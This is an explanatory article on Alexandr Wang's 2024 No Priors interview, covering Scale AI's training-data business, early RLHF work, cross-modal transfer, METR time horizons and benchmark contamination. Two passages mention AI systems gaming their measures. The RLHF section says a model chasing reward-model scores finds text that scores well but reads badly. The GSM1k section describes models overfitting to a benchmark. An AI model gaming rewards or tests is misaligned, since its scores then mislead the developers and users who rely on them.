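# Alexandr Wang's 2024 interview on the No Priors podcast

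## The interview and Wang's case for making more training data

The investors Sarah Guo and Elad Gil interviewed Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, in the No Priors podcast episode *The Data Foundry for AI with Alexandr Wang from Scale*, dated 22 May 2024 (titled "No Priors Ep. 65 | With Scale AI CEO Alexandr Wang" on YouTube). Scale, a San Francisco company, sells training data, which is the text, images, recordings and human judgments that AI models learn from. Wang described AI development as a loop in which a company gathers or makes data, trains a model on it, tests the model, and repeats the process with new data aimed at the weaknesses it found. From this he predicted slow, steady progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can. His forecast rests on the claim that models need ever more data,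 and that because the easily obtained data has run out, somebody has to make the rest.

Wang founded Scale in 2016, at 19, with Lucy Guo (not the podcast's host), after a year at MIT. Goldman and Garfinkle (2025) report in *Inside the rise of Alexandr Wang and Meta's $14 billion bet* that the two first planned a product for a doctors' concierge service before settling on labelling data. Their first market was self-driving cars, whose developers needed people to mark the difference between, say, a windblown plastic bag and a pedestrian. Wang told No Priors that around 2019 it was unclear where the next big use of AI would come from, so Scale took on satellite and other overhead imagery for the US government and, at about the same time, small experiments with OpenAI on language models. Those experiments became its main business. Goldman (2024) reported in *Scale AI secures $1B funding at $14B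 valuation* that by May 2024 Scale's customers included OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and generative AI made up 90 percent of its business.

Wang had a large stake in the argument. In Scale AI's *Scale's Series F* (2024), posted on 21 May, he announced $1 billion of financing at a valuation of $13.8 billion. He told Goldman he expected annual recurring revenue of $1.4 billion by the end of 2024, and a profit. Revenue for the year was about $870 million (not quite the same measure), and in July 2025 the company cut staff and said it was not profitable.

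Gil owned part of Scale. The post lists Gil among the round's new investors, and Fortune (2025) still counted Gil among the company's backers in June 2025. Sarah Guo's known tie was personal, and Guo opened the episode by recalling that Wang had started Scale "in my house" in 2016. Scale's investor list for the round includes neither Guo nor Guo's firm, Conviction, and Fortune (2025) did not name Scale among the firm's investments in a profile of Conviction, so there is no evidence that Guo held shares. The hosts congratulated Wang on the fundraise and mentioned AMD, Cisco and Meta as investors, but the transcript does not mention Gil's stake. Wang was predicting a growing need for data, which Scale sells, and a part-owner of the company was asking some of the questions, though this does not make Wang's argument wrong.

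### How Scale's labellers trained early language models

Scale started working on language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After its first round of training, a language model predicts the next token, a unit of text that averages about four characters of English, but this is not the same as doing what a user wants. For most tasks nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can say which of several answers they prefer. RLHF uses those preferences to train the model.

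Wang said that Scale worked with OpenAI on the first RLHF experiments on GPT-2, an early language model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) supports this account. The researchers collected their labels through Scale, which received written instructions and about 100 example comparisons.

1. GPT-2 produced four continuations of a passage, or four summaries of an article, and a labeller picked the best.
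2. The researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to give each text a score *r*. The reward model treats the chance that a labeller picks a given text as exp(*r*) for that text divided by the sum of exp(*r*) over all four, and training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible.
3. The language model then wrote new texts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring texts more likely.

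The third step has an obvious weakness. The reward model is only a rough copy of human judgment, and a language model that chases its scores hard enough will find text that scores well and reads badly. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for straying from the original model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y the text, ρ the probability the original model gave that text, π the probability the model in training gives it, and β the strength of the penalty. If training has made a text 100 times more likely, that text loses about 4.6β points.

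The method needed very little data for style. After 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the tuned model's cheerful or vivid continuations to the untuned model's 86 percent of the time. Summaries took 60,000 comparisons and went less well. The models became what Ziegler and colleagues called "smart copiers", which mostly lifted whole sentences from the article and skipped irrelevant openings. Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none to penalise copying, and some seem to have checked for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate, which taught the models to copy. Labellers even preferred these summaries to human-written ones, though not to a crude baseline that copied the article's first three sentences.

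The researchers agreed with Scale's labellers 38 percent of the time on sentiment and 46 percent on one of the summary tasks, where random choice would give 25 percent. But they agreed with one another only about 60 percent of the time, so much of the disagreement came from the task itself. They also called it "perilous" to grade a model with the same pool of people who had trained it, since the model may have learned that pool's quirks. Another result is relevant to Wang's loop. When the team kept collecting comparisons on the model's latest summaries and retrained the reward model as it went, labellers preferred the resulting summaries 71 percent of the time over those produced using a single batch of comparisons collected at the start.

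OpenAI managed its labellers more closely in the next round. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), it hired people through Scale, Upwork and Lionbridge and paid them to go through training. It kept those who were quick enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and dismissed the weakest.

InstructGPT followed in 2022. Wang described it as the precursor of ChatGPT and said that Scale had worked on it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of 40 contractors, and *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) says that OpenAI found them through Upwork and Scale. Scale thus supplied some of the workers, while OpenAI designed the method. The method now had an extra first step, in which labellers wrote good answers themselves and GPT-3 learned to imitate them before any ranking began. The datasets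 were small, with about 13,000 prompts for the written answers and 33,000 for the rankings. Yet labellers preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

That is probably the best early evidence for Wang's general view, since a modest amount of careful human data outweighed a hundredfold difference in model size. Quality was again measured by the labellers' own taste. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the method fits a model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers. In a preliminary check, labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the gain is less likely to have come only from the quirks of the original team.

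### Scarcity as a choice

Wang's argument for making more data starts from three pillars: algorithms, compute (processing power) and data. This is a fair description of what goes into a model. Wang said it struck him as a student in 2016 that the image-recognition networks he was training were mostly a product of their data. Research labs were working on algorithms and Nvidia on chips, he said, but "nobody" was focused on data. His claim about data is a simplification, because Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Appen were already selling human annotation.

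Wang told No Priors that "we've kind of exhausted all the easy data", meaning data on the open internet. Models could no longer learn much from Reddit comments, yet their need for data was growing. According to the post on the funding round, scaling laws, the measured regularities that link a model's performance to its size, data and compute, imply that bigger models will need exponentially more data. Wang argued that the industry can choose whether to run out of tokens. The web's text was a by-product of people doing other things, but new data is made deliberately, so its quantity depends on how much companies will spend.

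Wang wanted to produce "frontier data", new material that advanced models can still learn from: the worked reasoning of mathematicians, doctors and lawyers, records of AI agents carrying out tasks, more of the world's languages, video and audio. His first source was experts. He argued that experts who improve a model even slightly have enormous influence, because the improvement carries over to every later use of the model, and he thought this drew them to the work as much as the money did. The work paid about $30 to $60 an hour, according to Goldman's reading of job listings. Scale had earlier relied on tens of thousands of gig workers in Africa and Asia, through its subsidiary Remotasks, and had drawn criticism for low and late pay. Scale replied that delays were exceedingly rare.

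The word "choice" leaves out the cost of expert data. If an expert writes 700 tokens an hour, about 500 words, at $45 an hour, a trillion tokens would cost around $64 billion. That is some 45 times the recurring revenue that Wang hoped Scale would reach that year. At such prices, experts cannot match the web's volume of text. The argument works only if each of their tokens is vastly more valuable for training than a token of ordinary text, or if something makes experts far more productive.

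Wang's "hybrid" data was meant to do the second. Synthetic data is training data that a model generates; in the hybrid version, the model does most of the writing and people correct it. Goldman described a model drafting a research paper and people then improving it. Wang thought such data could be accurate enough only if human experts checked it, and he expected that they would always be needed.

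### A bank's archive and GPT-4

Private company data was the remaining source. Wang said JPMorgan has 150 petabytes of proprietary data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), while OpenAI trained GPT-4 on less than one petabyte. He did not say where he got either number.

The comparison is between unlike things. GPT-4's training data had already been selected and filtered for learning, while a bank's storage presumably holds transaction tables, system logs, scanned forms, recorded calls and several backups of each. The lower figure is also very loose, because a petabyte of plain text, at four bytes per token, would be 250 trillion tokens.

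Suppose for illustration that 0.01 percent of the bank's 150 petabytes were usable text. That would be 15 terabytes, or about 3.75 trillion tokens. At 1 percent it would be 375 trillion tokens, and at 0.001 percent it would be 375 billion. The true share is not public, so the archive's size alone is a poor basis for estimating how much usable text it holds.

Wang made a similar point a few minutes later, telling No Priors that high-quality data "can be 10,000 times more valuable" than a company's ordinary data. He cited no measurement, and the number is best read as emphasis. Taken at face value, though, it would make the 15 usable terabytes worth as much as 150 petabytes of ordinary data. The scarce resource would then be the ability to find the valuable data, a service Scale was selling to companies.

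By September Wang had softened the claim. In *Unlocking AI's Future* (George and Wang, 2024), the investor David George recalled the JPMorgan figure as "15 petabytes or something" and asked whether it was overrated. Wang did not correct the number. He said that much company data is probably not very relevant, though some is "hyper-valuable", and that companies struggle to use any of it because it is so badly organised. His example was wealth management, where a bank's past dealings with clients have almost no counterpart on the internet. Those records give a bank a good reason to train its own model, but they do less to relieve the general data shortage, since the bank is unlikely to share them with OpenAI. Even a company's right to use its own data can be uncertain. Wang recalled that Meta ran into regulatory trouble in Europe after training image recognition on public Instagram photos.

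### What filled the gap

In the same conversation Wang said that the labs had "kind of run out" of easily available data, and George added that everyone had had the same access to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The public web no longer gave any lab an advantage over another, and it lacked some of the data the labs now wanted. This is a narrower claim than saying that there was no text left to use. Wang gave the example of a person who looks something up, writes a short program, hits an error and tries again. Hardly anyone records that sort of work, so collecting more web text would not supply it.

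Money did go into human data. Newcomer's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang in the Driver's Seat With Meta Deal* reported in June 2025 that start-ups such as Handshake were going after Scale's market as human training of models became more critical. On 24 July 2025, No Priors interviewed Edwin Chen, the founder of Surge AI, a rival that had by then outgrown Scale, in an episode titled "The Power of Quality Human Data". Chen's theme, quality over volume, was thus the same as that of Wang's 10,000-to-1 remark, and Chen had the same commercial interest in it. Because both men sell human data, their customers' spending is better evidence of its importance than their own statements.

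Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers is the development that fits Wang's 2024 account least well. A model attempts a mathematics or coding problem many times, a program checks each result, and training makes the successful reasoning more likely. People still have to supply problems and write reliable checkers, but no labeller ranks the answers and no expert writes out the reasoning. One good problem can yield thousands of useful attempts. In a sense this is synthetic data with an automatic corrector instead of a human one. It works best where right and wrong are clear, so experts still have more to do in law or medicine than in arithmetic.

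Meta's Muse Spark combines several of these substitutes. Kahn (2026) reported in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta matched the abilities of its previous model with less than a tenth of the computing power, which it credited to better architecture, optimisation and data curation. Meta also said that its reinforcement learning now gave "smooth, predictable gains". Muse Spark scored 89.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level reasoning, compared with 94.3 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta did not say how much each change contributed, but an efficiency gain of that size weakens the argument that scaling laws imply an exponentially growing need for data, because better methods get more out of the same text. It is harder to establish how much synthetic text went into such models, because the leading labs seldom publish the make-up of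 their training sets.

### Meta's purchase and Wang's advice

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a nonvoting 49 percent stake in Scale and hired Wang. The deal valued Scale at about $29 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier. A source told Goldman and Garfinkle that Meta also agreed to spend at least $500 million a year on Scale's data for five years. Wang stayed on as Scale's chairman, and Newcomer's *Wang Sells But Keeps Control of Scale AI* reported that the voting rights to Meta's stake would pass to him.

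The deal damaged Scale's neutrality among the labs, which Wang had long advertised. Google and OpenAI were soon reported to be planning to stop using Scale. Some observers suspected that Meta wanted to deprive its rivals of data. Ryan Kolln, chief executive of the competing firm Appen, doubted this, arguing that a lab benefits from having several suppliers with different specialities.

Scale has since moved toward building software for companies and governments. Scale AI (2026) named Francis deSouza, formerly of Google Cloud, as chief executive from 10 August 2026, and described data and applications as its two core businesses. The company expects applications to overtake data within 18 months, according to Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO*. DeSouza told Axios that the need for data labelling would also keep growing.

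Wang became Meta's chief AI officer and head of its Superintelligence Labs. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) describes how he got there. In April 2025, after Meta's Llama 4 models were received poorly, Mark Zuckerberg phoned Wang for advice, and two days later Wang sent him a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's place. Zuckerberg recalls that its first principle was that a lab does not need many people and that "talent density is the thing that matters", and that its second was a willingness to start from scratch.

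Neither principle is about data. That doesn't show that Wang changed his mind, since Zuckerberg was asking how to repair a lab that had bought data from Scale since 2019, and only Zuckerberg's recollection of the memo is public. Meta's budget may be better evidence. The company expects capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, and the guaranteed $500 million for Scale's data is less than 0.4 percent of that, although it is a minimum for one supplier. Meta did adopt Wang's loop, partly outside his own lab. Kahn reported that in March 2026 the company set up a separate engineering organisation under Maher Saba, who reports to the chief technology officer, to build what an internal memo called "the data engine that helps our models get better, faster".

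## Whether AI learns one skill at a time and keeps needing human experts

Near the end of the episode, the hosts asked Wang what he believes about AI that others don't. He answered that the path to AGI "looks a lot more like curing cancer than developing a vaccine". A vaccine here stands for a single discovery that solves the whole problem, whereas cancer is many diseases, and curing one helps little with the next. His argument has five steps.

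1. Models have "very limited generality", so solving one problem helps little with another.
2. The same holds between media. Training on video does little for text, and text does little for video.
3. Each area of ability therefore needs its own data flywheel, meaning its own loop of new data, training and testing.
4. AGI will therefore arrive through many small, separate advances.
5. Progress will therefore be slow and steady for some time, and society will be able to adapt.

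Wang used "slow" to mean something like a decade, after which people would look back and realise they had built AGI. Many people would call that fast, but Wang was ruling out a sudden jump.

The fifth step does not follow from the fourth. If AGI requires N separate skills, each skill takes one team T months, and k teams work in parallel, the whole job takes about N × T / k months. For example, if there were 200 skills and each took six months, one team would need a century, while 50 teams would need two years. Wang's argument is about N but leaves out k, which grows with investment and with every model that can do part of the work.

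### From video to text and back

A host asked about using video as the basis for a world model, which is a model's internal representation of how the physical world behaves. Wang called this a "great narrative" without strong scientific evidence so far, but said the evidence might come. Several groups have since run experiments to test the idea.

In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and another on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of uncaptioned video. They compared the models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, on two collections that neither had trained on. The model with video did slightly better on text similar to its training data and worse on less similar text. That is little benefit from doubling the training data, so Wang was nearly right about whether video helps with text.

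Text helped vision much more. When the researchers added text to a fixed amount of visual data, the model generated better images at every budget they tried. They also, in effect, tested Wang's idea of separate flywheels. One model trained on 100 billion tokens of questions about images. Others trained on only 20 billion such tokens, plus 80 billion tokens of video, captioned images or plain text. All the mixed models answered questions about images better than the specialised one.

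Robot navigation gave a similar result. A model trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation data and 50 billion of ordinary video planned routes better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of navigation data. In another test, raising navigation data's share of the training mix above 1 percent brought almost no improvement. This bears directly on the host's question, because if each skill depended mainly on its own data, the models trained on more navigation data should have done better in both tests.

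A second study from Meta, *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), found the same imbalance. When its researchers held visual data at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of text, every category of image understanding improved. Adding image-understanding data to a fixed amount of text lowered language scores slightly. The researchers mostly blame the captions, which differ in style from ordinary prose.

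Training on images seems to help models answer written questions about spatial layout. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of six sizes on 250 billion tokens of text, with and without 75 billion tokens of images and image-text documents. Average scores on 16 text benchmarks were about the same either way. But models trained on images did better on written questions about mazes and maps, with no picture supplied, and their lead grew with model size.

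The same study makes it possible to calculate how the transfer affects computation. Suppose a text-only model needs computing power C to predict text to a given accuracy. According to the fitted curves, a model trained on 0.3 image-data tokens for every text token reaches that accuracy using 0.899C on text. It also uses 0.3 × 0.899C, or about 0.27C, on the image data, for a total of about 1.169C. The images therefore reduce the text computation by about 10 percent but raise the total by about 17 percent. A lab that wants only better text prediction would do better to train on more text, unless good text has run out, as Wang argued.

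*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) also provides some evidence about the mechanism. When researchers removed a pattern of internal activity linked to visual training from several models, the models got worse at spatial problems in text, but their performance on logic problems held up.

Reasoning methods transfer between media more easily than facts do. *X-Reasoner* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model whose reasoning training used only text. The model scored 69 percent on MathVista, a test of mathematics with figures, and outperformed similar-sized models that had trained extensively on images. In *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026), text-only training raised a model's score on an audio-visual agent test from 3.6 to 13.1, nearly matching the 13.3 from training on all the media, though these scores are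 all low.

Reasoning can also transfer from images to text. *Generalizing from SIMPLE to HARD Visual Reasoning* (2025) reports that a model trained on hard problems shown as images solved about 86 percent of hard problems of the same kinds posed in writing.

The best evidence for Wang's view concerns facts. *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models that learned something from descriptions had trouble recognising it in images, and vice versa. Larger models learned more within each medium, but models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters all carried a similar share of what they had learned over to the other medium.

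### From one skill to another

Transfer within text is just as uneven. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, separately in each of four domains, including science, logic and puzzles. Its score on a mathematics test rose by about 20 percentage points whichever domain it was trained on. Its logic and puzzle scores improved mainly when it was trained on logic and puzzles.

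*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of training environments, argues that models learn a great deal of mathematics, code and science from text in their first round of training, and that reinforcement learning mostly draws that knowledge out. This seems more likely than puzzles having taught the model mathematics. Abstract logic is rarer in the original text, and practising it does little to improve other skills. On this account, models learn broadly from general text early on, and later training is narrower.

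The effects of later training are also hard to predict. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a Qwen model and a Gemma model trained on the same mathematics data both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other declined. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found only limited gains outside mathematics in models further trained only on mathematics.

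A developer who wants a model to be good at tax law therefore cannot rely on training it in mathematics, and will probably have to create tax problems and a way to grade the answers. This part of Wang's argument has held up best. Developers still build training environments field by field, but these environments need far fewer human-written answers than the flywheels Wang described.

### Why Wang said "never"

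Wang separately argued that people would remain useful. He thought a model alone should be compared with a person working with a model, and he expected the pair to do better for a "very long time". He pointed to models' odd failures. They could decode ROT13, a common cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, but not ROT8, which shifts it eight. They also showed the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B may fail to work out that B is A.

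Such failures are good evidence that models do not think as people do, but weaker evidence that people will always improve the results. That would require the errors to persist in later models, and people to notice and correct them without spoiling answers that were already right.

Gil raised Med-PaLM 2, a Google medical model whose answers physicians had ranked above those of the average physician. A cardiologist still did better than the model on cardiology, but a general practitioner did not. Gil asked when human expertise would stop adding anything, and whether that would be in three years or never.

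"I think it's never," Wang said. He argued that people can pursue goals over a lifetime because biology has shaped them to survive and reproduce. Models learn from "little nuggets of human intelligence", and he thought they were bad at sustaining that intelligence for long. Guo asked whether a breakthrough in planning might solve this. Wang expected breakthroughs to improve performance dramatically, but he still thought the limit was "somewhat fundamental", because nobody trained models to work toward loosely defined goals over long periods and "we don't have the environments" to do so.

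The second reason weakens the "never", because companies can build environments. The argument about lifelong goals is also not an answer to Gil. A patient asking about chest pain needs a correct answer within minutes, and a doctor's ability to plan a career doesn't help with that.

Wang treated three claims as one when he said that a person improves a model's answers, that people must supply its training data, and that progress is slow. Any one of these can be true without the others. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and within hours it was stronger than a leading chess program. A language model can depend on millions of people's writing and still produce an answer that none of them could improve. A client who explains what a report is for may improve the result a great deal without providing any training data.

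### People and models working together

The older evidence is mostly against Wang's first claim. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. Pairs tended to beat the better partner when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. They also did worse at making decisions and better at creating content. Many of the experiments used systems much weaker than today's models, so the averages are out of date. But a person who cannot tell when the model is right will still sometimes overrule a correct answer.

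METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a pilot study in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This measures how much a better model helps a person. Testing Wang's claim would require comparing people using Fable 5 with Fable 5 working alone.

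Wang's view has stronger support on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. No program can automatically check the answers to either task. Experts still add something on such tasks in late 2026, but this evidence falls far short of supporting "never".

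### Tasks that take hours

Wang's claim that models cannot keep going for long is easier to measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length means the time a human expert needs. METR times skilled professionals on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs each model on the tasks several times, and fits a curve of this form:

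P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the model has a 50 percent chance of success. A two-hour horizon thus refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and the model usually finishes much sooner.

When Wang spoke, the best models had time horizons of minutes, so his picture of a "shot glass" of intelligence was fair. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March that already looked much too conservative to her.

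The exact figures are uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is an update that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks.

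Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a horizon estimated at 12 hours might really be about 5 or 28.

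Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Recent growth has come in the range where longer tasks are harder.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because they are self-contained and a program can score the result. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some of that gap may come from converting general benchmark scores into METR's measure. Even so, the gap is the strongest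 evidence that Wang's point about long, loosely defined work still applies. Models have improved much more on long tasks than a fundamental limit would suggest, but they are still much less reliable when the task is messy.

### The pace of progress and Wang's later views

"Slow" has fared worst of the three claims. Horizons on software tasks went from minutes to many hours in under two years, and Cotra expected too little. Research may be speeding up as well. Newsroom America reports METR's finding that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. That estimate is hard for outsiders to check. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. If the estimate is roughly right, people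 and models are working well together, as Wang expected, and their collaboration is speeding up progress.

Whether society has time to adapt depends more on how well AI does real work than on its benchmark scores. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the popular forecasts implied. So Wang's conclusion could still be partly right for offices and hospitals, even though progress on software benchmarks was faster than he forecast.

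Wang now seems to describe the pace differently. According to a summary of his July 2026 talk, Y Combinator's *Alexandr Wang* (2026), he described AI as advancing exponentially and making intelligence abundant, with human vision and ambition as the remaining bottleneck. People still matter in this account, but for choosing what to do rather than for the expertise and long-term reasoning he cited in 2024. His commercial position had also changed, from selling experts' data to building models at Meta.

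His other interviews since the move add less. In May 2026 he gave his first interview about the new job to Core Memory, for *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026). *Alexandr Wang on Meta*, by SuanNi, summarises him as arguing that the AI endgame is far from over, which fits either a slow or a fast forecast. In October Wang and Zuckerberg went on the podcast *Cheeky Pint* and, Witman reports, discussed the cost of Meta's bet. Zuckerberg recalled talk of spending $100 billion or $200 billion and asking Wang whether he was sure it would work. Wang recalled Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, telling him repeatedly that "this model has to work".

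## Testing models on questions they have not seen

Most of the evidence about how fast AI is improving comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks used to compare models. Wang told No Priors that the academic benchmarks the industry relied on were "fraught with issues". Many models had trained on the questions or on close copies of them, a problem known as contamination. A contaminated model can recall an answer it could not have worked out, so its score overstates its ability. Researchers call a model overfitted when it does better on a benchmark than on new questions of the same kind, whether or not it trained on the benchmark's questions.

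Wang wanted experts to test models on held-out questions, which stay private so that models cannot train on them, and he wanted the rankings to be public. He thought governments and companies needed such tests before they could trust AI systems. Testing was also a stage in the loop he described.

### Scale's copy of a school mathematics test

Scale had just tried this with GSM8k, a public set of about 8,500 word problems that need only basic arithmetic. By April 2024 the best models scored above 95 percent on it. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compares models' scores on GSM8k with their scores on GSM1k, a new set built for the study to be as similar to GSM8k as possible. If the two sets are equally hard, a lower score on GSM1k suggests that the GSM8k score was inflated.

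People wrote all the new problems without help from a language model. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems of a given difficulty and wrote a new one that took the same number of steps to solve. Reviewers checked the resulting 2,108 problems, then other people solved them without seeing the answers. The team threw out any problem where the solver's answer differed from the writer's, which left 1,419. The loss of about a third suggests that even school arithmetic problems are hard to write without errors or ambiguity. A quality audit left 1,375. Models make more mistakes with large numbers, so the researchers then dropped problems until the answers were about as large as GSM8k's. The final set has 1,205 problems (the first version of the paper gave 1,250).

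The researchers checked in several ways that the old and new problem sets were comparable. They showed 19 people groups of five problems, four old and one new, and paid them for spotting the new one. The participants picked correctly 21.83 percent of the time, against 20 percent for guessing. Over 1,205 attempts, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in nine. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.36 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.07 old ones, so the new set may be slightly easier, though 14 people are too few to be sure. Two language models trained on data from before GSM8k existed did about equally well on both sets, but these models are weak and solve few problems of either kind.

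Accuracy fell by up to 8 percent on the new problems. In the first version of the paper, which was current when Wang spoke, the largest drop was 13 percent. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new set. The leading models, including GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, showed little or no overfitting.

Wang said that some models did really well and others "much worse than the reported performance", but he did not say which. The difference matters because the public benchmark was a roughly accurate measure of whether GPT-4 could do school arithmetic. Even the overfitted models had learned something, since in the first version Phi-3 lost almost 10 percent and still solved more than 68 percent of the new problems.

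To find out whether memorising explained the drops, the researchers measured how readily each model would reproduce the GSM8k test:

(1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to each token xᵢ given the tokens before it, and c is the number of characters in the text. Dividing by c allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. A high value suggests the model has seen the text before.

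Models with higher values tended to have bigger drops. The final abstract reports this link as Spearman's r² = 0.36, but in the body of the paper 0.36 is the correlation itself, which would make r² 0.13. The paper's Kendall's tau of 0.29 fits the lower figure better. Either way, memorising leaves most of the differences between models unexplained.

One of the most overfitted models had a fairly low value. Its developers had trained it with a reward model built on synthetic data, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this taught it how to reason correctly through GSM8k problems without showing it the problems themselves. They also suggest that some developers collect training data that resembles a benchmark, which keeping the questions private does not prevent. Such data is close to what Scale sells, since data made to fix a model's weakness in arithmetic will closely resemble an arithmetic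 test.

### What became of the private rankings

Wang announced on the podcast that Scale would launch public rankings based on private tests, with new questions every few months, "kind of like an Olympics for LLMs". The rankings appeared a week later, on 29 May 2024. Scale AI's *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024) lists coding, instruction following, mathematics and multilingual ability as the first subjects. SEAL is Scale's Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab. Experts wrote the questions from scratch, and Scale screened its graders with interviews and with tasks whose answers it already knew.

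DeepLearning.AI's *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests* describes how Scale scored the models. In mathematics, answers to GSM1k questions were marked right or wrong. In the other subjects, people compared two models' answers to the same questions and judged which was better and by how much. Scale turned these judgments into ratings with a variant of Elo, the chess rating system. In standard Elo, a player rated 100 points above another should win about 64 percent of the time.

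Scale has to send its private questions to a developer's servers to test a model that runs there, and the developer could keep them. Scale therefore normally allowed a developer's models into a ranking only the first time that developer encountered the questions, with exceptions for major launches. The mathematics ranking later included Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 and new versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro from August, although their developers' earlier models had already taken the test. A strict rule would have required a new test for almost every release, and scores from different tests are hard to compare.

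Scale Labs' *Math* marks that ranking as deprecated as of January 2025, less than eight months after its launch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was first with 96.6 percent, and the top seven models were within two points of one another. The test was still mostly private, but it had become so easy that it no longer separated the best models. Scale has since published a GSM1k dataset on Hugging Face, as the researchers had promised to do by the end of 2025.

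Scale now lists the other original rankings as "Legacy" too, but it has kept making new ones. Scale AI (2026) counted 15 new benchmarks and more than 450 published evaluations in 2025. In *Introducing Scale Labs*, Liu (2026) announced a larger research group that took over SEAL's work in March 2026. Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* now covers more than 20 benchmarks, many of them for AI agents. It uses both private and public questions, so Scale has kept Wang's public rankings but relaxed his insistence on private tests.

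### Harder tests and wrong answers

Humanity's Last Exam, which Scale made with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, is an example of the compromise. It has 2,500 public questions at the edge of expert knowledge, and Scale Labs keeps another set private to check for overfitting. Phan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Humanity's Last Exam* that the best model scored 8 percent on the full set. By April 2025 the best score was 18.8 percent, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025). In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

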